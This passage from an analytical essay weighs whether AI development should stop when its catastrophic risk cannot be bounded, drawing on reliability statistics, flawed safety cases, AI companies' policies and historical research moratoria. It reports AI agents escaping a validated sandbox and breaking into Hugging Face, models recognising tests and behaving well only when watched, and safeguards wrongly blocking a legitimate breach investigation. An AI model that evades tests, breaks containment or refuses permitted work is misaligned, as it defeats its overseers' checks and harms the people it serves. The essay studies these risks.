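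The upper limit is also higher than the best estimate of the risk. With no other information, a common estimate after *n* clean trials is about 1/*n*, a third of the limit. An analyst who cautiously multiplies the limits for four steps of an accident gets a figure 81 times as high as one who multiplies the estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can backfire in later decisions and recommends being "candid" instead, by using all the information available. That is good advice for surgery, where doctors know a lot about similar operations, but people start with such different beliefs about a new AI system that the estimate depends heavily on whose beliefs are used.

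### Why trials of AI systems count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent real use. Trials of an AI model are usually neither.

Every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same flaws. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 tasks, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and the model always gets the same result on every wording of a task. The testers then have only 300 independent trials, so the limit is 1 in 100.

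Real use also differs from the test. Attackers look for the inputs that testers missed, and a model may recognise a test. If it recognises 95% of the trials and always behaves well in those, only 1,500 of the 30,000 are informative, so the limit is 1 in 500. Testers also have to simulate opportunities to cause a catastrophe and assume that the model would behave the same way in a real one. The count starts again with each new model, because a clean record for one is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

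### What engineers learned from flight software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software far simpler than an AI model. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait for the first failure would average over 1.1 million years with one copy running continuously, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

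Finding and repairing bugs doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target failure rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the rarest bugs take the longest to appear.

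Engineers also tried having three teams write the same program separately and having the computer take a majority vote. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. People find the same parts of a problem difficult and make similar mistakes. Testing can't establish independence at this level either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers would probably not see a joint failure in a century of running them.

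A developer that multiplies the failure rates of a sandbox and a monitor faces the same difficulty. To test directly whether the two fail independently, it would have to run the combined system long enough to see both fail at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. If a system has run for a time *t* without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it survives a further time *s* is about

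*t* / (*t* + *s*).

If the only evidence about a system is one year of safe operation, it has about a 92% chance of another safe month but only an even chance of another safe year. Knowing how engineers built the system can justify better odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these would be good enough for the most critical uses. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

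AI developers can test thousands of copies of a model, whereas Butler and Finelli thought the budget for testing a flight system would rarely allow more than ten copies. Astra's attack on the hardened browser took 29 hours. With 1,000 copies of the whole set-up, a developer could run 30,000 trials of that length in about 36 days. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 on a well-defined failure, finding the computing time is therefore much easier than making the trials resemble the situations in which a catastrophe would start.

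### When the safety argument may be wrong

When testing can't establish a low enough limit on the risk, a developer can argue for one based on how the system works. For instance, engineers might calculate that a disconnected computer has no physical means of sending out a file. The resulting risk estimate assumes that the calculation is right.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

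P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only that figure. Suppose it is 1 in a million, the argument is 99.9% likely to be sound, and the risk is 1% if it is not. The total is about 11 in a million, and ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

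| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1% | About 1,000 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.1 in a million |

Limiting the damage that would follow if the argument were wrong greatly reduces the total risk, while making the calculated risk a thousand times lower barely changes it.

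Ord and colleagues judge how often scientific arguments fail by citing an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine the safety case for a particle collider on Long Island. Physicists had calculated that the chance of it creating a form of matter able to consume the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

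The argument did contain a flaw, which two other researchers found after the collider had been running for five years. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the Moon had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But even if such collisions could destroy planets, anyone able to check the record would be on a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected for this and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, but for those five years nobody had known that the conclusion would hold once the flaw was corrected.

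*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify so small an estimate of the actual risk.

Safety arguments for AI have a short and poor record. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox the company had validated, and one of the two assumptions in its September safety case was false. Two failures are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they make a 0.1% chance of error look optimistic. Neither led to a catastrophe, so the risk of one when such an argument fails may be well below 1% for today's models, but there is no good reason to expect it to stay that low as models become more capable.

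The formula also shows why another safeguard may not be enough to justify resuming work. If the new safeguard depends on the same reasoning as the existing ones, it mostly lowers the risk that remains if that reasoning is sound, which was already small. A second argument for safety, based on different assumptions, reduces the overall risk more. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments, along with independent checks of the calculations and a team whose job is to argue that the risk is real.

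### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, and the United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at any temperature a bomb could produce. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

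The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that this had never been possible. Assuming a limit of three in a million and a 1% chance of ignition if the calculation was wrong, the scientists had to be at least 99.97% sure of their calculation.

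It is hard to say whether they were justified in being that confident. The bomb designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, were excellent physicists who knew that the stakes were high. Ord and colleagues describe how they still miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

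The atmosphere calculation was still much better evidence than anyone has about advanced AI. It dealt with a single mechanism, and the physicists could compare two measurable quantities. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do, so they can't calculate a margin of safety in the same way.

### Weitzman's theorem on extreme losses

Some economists argue that when nobody knows how bad or how likely the worst outcomes are, those outcomes can dominate a decision even if they are improbable. The table uses invented figures to show why. Each time the loss gets ten times bigger, its chance falls by a factor of 100 in one case and 10 in the other.

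| Loss | Chance, falling 100-fold | Adds to the average | Chance, falling 10-fold | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | $0.1 million | 0.01% | $10 million |

If the rows continued forever, the average loss would be about $11 million with the faster-falling chances, but it would have no limit with the slower-falling ones, because each row adds another $10 million. A distribution whose chances fall this slowly has a "fat tail".

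The economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In what follows, *C* is people's consumption at some future date as a share of today's, and *Y* is its natural logarithm, so *C* = e^*Y*. Weitzman assumed that an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−*η*), where *η* is a positive measure of risk aversion. Its value therefore grows without limit as *C* approaches zero.

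If *Y* followed a bell curve of known width, the average value of an extra unit would be finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited amount of data, and allowing for their uncertainty gives *Y* a fat tail. As *Y* falls, the value of an extra unit then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite:

E[*C*^(−*η*)] = ∞.

On these assumptions, there is no limit to what people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future.

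The infinity disappears if consumption can't fall below some minimum, if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a maximum, or if people know enough to rule out very wide distributions. Weitzman set a minimum based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, and found that the result depended heavily on it. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much to spend, because the result can depend almost entirely on a figure nobody has good evidence for.

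William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If people valued consumption in this way, they would give up almost all of it to remove a tiny chance of losing everything. Almost any large danger, including asteroids and engineered diseases, would justify the same sacrifice, and society can't give up nearly everything for each of them.

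This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as an argument for a ban. Anyone who assigns extinction a finite loss, however large, gets a finite expected loss. An infinite loss would rule out every action with any chance of causing extinction, including a ban on AI, which could, for example, delay a defence against a pandemic. Assigning an infinite loss therefore can't settle whether to ban AI. The theorem is still a practical warning that an estimate that leaves out the worst outcomes may leave out most of the expected loss.

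### Where AI risk estimates stand

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examined whether companies could base their decisions directly on risk. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. An invented example is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability levels but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to choose their capability levels and then rely mainly on those levels, at least until the estimates improve.

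The estimates have improved, but they still don't provide an upper limit. Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two approaches. In the first, a team led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, breaks an attack into steps and takes baseline figures from past incidents. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given test score would raise the chance of success at each step, and a computer combines the estimates into a range for the yearly damage. In the second, a team led by Jackson estimates whether a cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold, using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how each factor changes the probability of the next.

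Both approaches can help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but they are less useful for showing that a system is safe. An analyst can model only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so the total may be an underestimate. The workshop's participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower limit on the risk. The models also need many inputs that affect each other. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and most models assume that none are, even though, for example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

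Analysts can't check the results against events, either. Insurers can compare a model of flooding with records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers in a controlled trial. They also recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions. Similar results would be reassuring, but the models could all be wrong if they omit the same danger.

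Regulators have not settled whether the remaining risk can be given an upper limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. This definition sets a minimum size for the harm, but "foreseeable and material" does not specify a probability.

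The companies' own policies contain few figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, so a company might do better in practice.

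Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticize five of these policies more harshly. The essay appeared in a series from MIRI but gives only its authors' views. Collman and colleagues found that no company stated what residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating one. Companies listed the dangers they could foresee and guarded against those, tacitly assuming that all other dangers together posed very little risk. They also tended to treat test results as the most a model could do, although a model may be able to do more than its tests show.

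Companies have since replaced some of the policies that Collman and colleagues reviewed, but the main criticism still applies. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk but gives no figure. Meta now admits that there may be risks it cannot bound, but does not say how much of such a risk it would accept.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a risk estimate even for dangers nobody has thought of, because a guess of 20% has very different implications from a guess of 0.2%. They expect an honest estimate to be so high that work would have to stop. A high estimate, if they can support it, is a better argument for stopping than the lack of an upper limit. It also doesn't require a complete model, because if the dangers analysts can already describe add up to an unacceptable risk, any they have missed can only increase it.

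### From "no agreed limit" to "stop"

Many industries carry on without the statistical proof that premise 4 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the main international standard for safety-related electronics recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli thought engineers were in "a terrible bind", because they had to either accept lower reliability or give up measuring it. Aviation regulators in effect chose the second option, and approve flight software largely by judging how carefully its developers designed and checked it. Flying has become very safe under this approach.

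Medicine also sets upper limits on risk. If 10,000 people receive a new vaccine in a trial and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for that side effect, which could still mean thousands of cases in a large country. Regulators still approve the vaccine if the benefits are large enough, and then watch for rare effects. In 2021 they found that AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in very roughly 1 in 100,000 people, far too few for the trials to have detected reliably, and many countries restricted its use.

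*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the general point that nobody can avoid acting on rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Banning a system also means acting on rough probabilities, since the harm from a ban has no firm limit either. The lack of an agreed limit on the risk is therefore not enough to justify stopping without an argument that going ahead is probably worse.

Critics sometimes say that worrying about unproven catastrophes would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't somehow destroy the world, but nobody can describe how it would, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. The two possibilities therefore cancel out. They don't cancel out for advanced AI, because people can describe how it could cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people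 claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Even if a route to extinction can be described, every step in it needs evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others, and they deliberately give no overall probability.

### When the missing limit is a reason to stop

Experts in aviation and medicine can rely on judgement because they find out when it is wrong. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators traced the crashes to flight-control software that had acted on faulty sensor readings. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software. The original approval was a terrible mistake, but people were still alive to correct it and could use what they had learned in the next approval.

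Cyberattacks mostly belong in this group. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and companies, insurers and governments have studied it and many smaller attacks. A forecast of the damage from a model at level C could be badly wrong, but losses would start to reveal the error, and society could respond. For such harm, the lack of an upper limit supports cautious, staged release with firm restrictions on what the model can access, but not permanently ending development.

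Extinction is different because there is no record of earlier cases and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, for the reason that undermined the collider argument. Near misses such as the July break-in show how a containment system fails, but not how often such a failure would kill everyone. If a system could plausibly cause extinction, the chance that its developer's safety argument is wrong will usually be larger than the risk the developer calculated, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate that chance.

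For a system like that, the lack of an upper limit on the risk is a strong reason to stop until people outside the company can defend one. The developer could not end the stop by adding a safeguard and vouching for it, because the doubt is about the developer's reasoning. Work could resume if several independent arguments put the risk below a level that a government had set in advance, or if the developer could keep the damage small even if every argument was wrong. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends judging software on explicit claims, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Outsiders can check the claim that a model cannot send data out of a particular building, but with current methods they cannot check the claim that it will not cause a catastrophe.

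## What a stop costs and what it achieves if others continue

A developer might accept that nobody can recall its model, verify its safeguards or limit its risk, and still refuse to stop because its competitors would continue. Whether that is a good reason depends on how much of the danger would remain if that developer stopped.

### How much risk a stop averts

Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe that a developer adds by going ahead, and *f* the share of that risk that would arise anyway from others. A stop then averts

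*p*(1 − *f*).

Suppose going ahead adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If competitors would create 90% of that risk anyway, a developer that stops alone averts only 0.2 points. If the leading developers all stop, and only 10% of the risk remains because some states cheat or refuse to join, the stop averts 1.8 points, or nine times as much. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured what share of the risk would remain after a stop.

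The value of *f* also depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who can't use one company's model to find software flaws can use another's, so *f* is high for misuse when competitors are close behind. It can be much lower for accidents. If two developers each run a system with an independent 2% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 3.96%. If one developer stops, the chance falls by 1.96 percentage points to the competitor's 2%, so *f* is only about 0.02.

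This reasoning fails if both systems would go wrong for the same reason, such as a flawed training method that both developers use. Either system might then cause the catastrophe, and *f* is close to 1. The reasoning also fails if the competitor reacts to the stop by running more copies or cutting its testing.

If only one developer stops, the overall risk can even rise. Suppose the most careful developer stops, and its customers, staff and investors move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. If stopping removes 2 points of risk but this move adds 2.5 points elsewhere, *f* is 1.25 and a catastrophe becomes 0.5 points more likely. This requires the competitor to be less careful and to become more dangerous because the other developer stopped. Both are plausible, but a company judging its own competitors has an interest in believing them.

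When one company stops, competitors also replace some of the benefits of its model. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the model's benefits are worth $15 billion. With *f* at 0.9, a lone stop averts $2 billion of expected damage. If competitors supply 90% of the benefits, society gives up only $1.5 billion. A joint stop that leaves 10% of both the expected damage and the benefits averts $18 billion and gives up $13.5 billion. Society gains from either stop on these figures, but a company that stops alone loses nearly all its income from the model. The argument that others will do it anyway therefore often explains a company's refusal to stop better than it justifies it.

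### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic removed it in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

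Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that a lone stop can raise the risk. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

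Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published the same day. Its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable states.

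Advocates of an unconditional stop would treat the ambiguous tests as a reason to stop, because the tests don't establish a defensible limit on the risk. Anthropic's complaint is that this uncertainty makes it hard to persuade anyone else to stop. Both can be right, since doubt about a model can be a good reason for caution even if it is unlikely to persuade a competitor.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the appendix was still in version 3.4 that July. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In version 3, Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that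 every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

These conditions are sensible because *f* is likely to be low when they hold. Either nobody else is about to create the risk, or the others are creating much less of it. But Anthropic needs good information about its competitors' unreleased models to know that the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

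Critics objected as much to the broken promise as to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

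The dispute continued on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky, who had argued for the change, replied that he had always seen if-then commitments mainly as a route to regulation. He had also suggested "escape clauses" that would apply if a developer outside the commitments came close to building a more capable model.

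If Anthropic meant its original pledge to depend on what competitors did, it would have been more honest to include an escape clause. Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone could do harm, but it could have foreseen that possibility as easily in 2023 as in 2026.

Another commenter disputed that the political climate was to blame, arguing that political will depends partly on what leading developers tell the public and that Amodei could help create it by declaring a pause possible and desirable. This is a strong objection to treating *f* as fixed. Each company's willingness to stop depends on what it expects the others to do, and Anthropic gave its competitors less reason to expect restraint when it dropped the pledge.

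### What Anthropic's own delay shows about cost

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever lost that belief.

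That last remark is somewhat at odds with the first reason, because authoritarian states could still go ahead after Anthropic stopped. It makes more sense if a company should avoid causing a catastrophe even when others might cause one, or if its own system adds a separate risk of accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

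Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The post also points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and can't check that the company moved it.

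Amodei called the six-week pause "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). However, smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, as *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports. The episode suggests that a leading company can withstand a short delay, but it gives very little indication of what would be lost in a stop with no end date.

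Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. He describes the 14-day wait as a trial, but the difference gives some idea of how much longer a company might wait if its competitors had to wait too.

### The case for stopping early and together

The best-developed case for a joint stop comes from MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would cap the computing power used in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but didn't enforce the stop elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up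 in a couple of years. A single American company that stopped would presumably be caught even sooner, because it has competitors at home.

Six months would help defenders repair software but would do little against the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues, a superintelligence that escapes human control. They think learning to build one safely could take decades, so they want every country that could build one to stop.

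They also want the stop to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would mean more intrusive inspections. AI chips are also spreading, and states might build secret facilities that inspectors would struggle to find.

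Better training methods add to the urgency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. Inspectors can track large data centres, but they could hardly monitor every office computer. The draft therefore also restricts research on such methods, a restriction that Scher and colleagues acknowledge is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

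Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. A halt would give up beneficial uses of more capable AI, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. Governments could also abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

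Whether a stop is worth these losses depends mostly on the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk would be unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. A survey of opinion can't establish how large the risk is, but even a 1% risk would justify very large losses.

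Like other arguments from extinction, this one applies at level C only if a model at that level is also a step towards one that nobody could control. Decades of worldwide inspections would be hard to defend if their only purpose were to prevent expensive cyberattacks.

Stopping early also means stopping on less evidence, which raises Bostrom's worry that a needless halt would discredit later ones. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. That is a reasonable answer, since governments would learn more about the danger while building the means to enforce a stop.

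### What defenders would lose

One cost of a stop is that the people who protect computer systems would have weaker tools, which is itself a safety risk. Technology companies made a related argument in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July urging American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the letter had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive shared it and later more than 70. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

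The companies accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks". But they argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also warned, in the text posted by Microsoft (2026), that relying on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure", whereas many outside researchers can test an open model and improve its safeguards.

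Anthropic did not sign. Days later, Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely", according to CBS News. His argument is stronger for dangerous models, since criminals can ignore any improved safeguard. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

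The companies' argument about defenders has better evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to work out what the attackers had done. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it. According to CBS News, the company used open-weight models instead.

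This is a good example of a safeguard hurting the people it should protect, when they most needed help. It is weaker evidence against a stop at level C, because Hugging Face could do the work with existing open models, and a rule against releasing more capable ones would not have taken those away. Closed developers could also give known investigators fewer restrictions, as OpenAI does through Daybreak Blue. But they would have to approve the investigators before an attack, since a victim can't wait weeks for approval.

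In cybersecurity, defenders lose much more from a stop on training than from a stop on release. If developers train a C-level model but don't release it, they can still use it to find and repair flaws, or let vetted defenders do so. Nobody gets that help if developers never train the model.

It also matters who else stops. If everyone obeyed a joint stop, attackers would have no C-level model either, so defenders would have less need of one. But if a hostile state trained one in secret, defenders elsewhere would face it with older tools. The remaining 10% of risk in the joint-stop example could then be more dangerous than the same 10% would be today.

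### Mirror bacteria

The closest parallel to the case for an unconditional stop on AI is the call not to create mirror bacteria. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in the journal *Science*. Many biological molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the other.

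Adamala and colleagues feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it spread in the wild, nobody could recall it. Scientists could make it depend on an artificial nutrient, but a mistake could defeat that safeguard, or somebody else could deliberately remove it.

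All three grounds for an unconditional stop apply to mirror bacteria, since nobody could put a confident limit on the damage either. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create them, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. No laboratory could meet that condition by improving its containment, so the stop is unconditional in the sense that matters for AI, although new evidence about the danger could end it.

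Some of the scientists had been working towards a mirror cell and gave that up. But society has lost little so far, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules without making a living mirror organism. These molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells. Scientists still disagree about the steps that lead up to a mirror cell, such as making a mirror ribosome, which would let them produce long mirror proteins more easily.

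No laboratory is known to have made a mirror bacterium, but this is only weak evidence that the stop works. Adamala and colleagues thought making one was probably at least a decade away, so hardly anyone has yet been able to break the stop.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off some experiments in recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing viruses might escape and spread. Berg had already postponed his own experiment to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium.

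The scientists asked for a pause mainly because nobody could reliably estimate the risk, a problem made worse by the possibility that escaped bacteria would multiply. They asked for it to last only until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to stop the organisms spreading.

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. They kept a small group of experiments off limits because existing containment was not good enough. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

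Scientists were able to end this stop because they had safeguards they could test. One was a weakened strain of bacteria that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory. Researchers could put the bacteria in ordinary conditions and count how many survived. With experience, they also found the work less dangerous than they had feared. AI developers can't yet test a safeguard against a more capable model this directly, because the model, unlike bacteria, may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

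If the pause on recombinant DNA research had lasted, it would have prevented the development of human insulin made by bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982, and much of modern biotechnology. Scientists were willing to stop such valuable work partly because they expected to resume within months.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Jackson and colleagues cite it among the treaties that treat a risk as intolerable. States may not keep such weapons under any safeguards, and the ban has no end date. The treaty still allows work on germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes.

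Supporters of the ban on biological weapons argued less from unverifiable safeguards than from moral revulsion and the weapons' limited military use. Living weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. The United States had already renounced them on its own in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought the country could rely on its nuclear weapons, and that biological weapons would mainly help poorer enemies. Stopping alone made sense even if others continued, because the country gave up very little and was then better placed to ask others to follow.

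The Biological Weapons Convention has been only partly effective. Nearly 190 states have joined, and few are thought to have had large programmes since. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, secretly expanded its programme after signing until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The convention has no inspection system, and talks to create one collapsed in 2001.

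For AI, this is the most worrying of the three precedents. A state that signed a joint stop and then cheated would have more to gain from going ahead than it did before the agreement, because its competitors would have stopped. The drafters of an AI agreement have one advantage, which is that large training runs are harder to hide. They need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. That advantage will shrink if training keeps getting cheaper.

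### Whether those stops were easier

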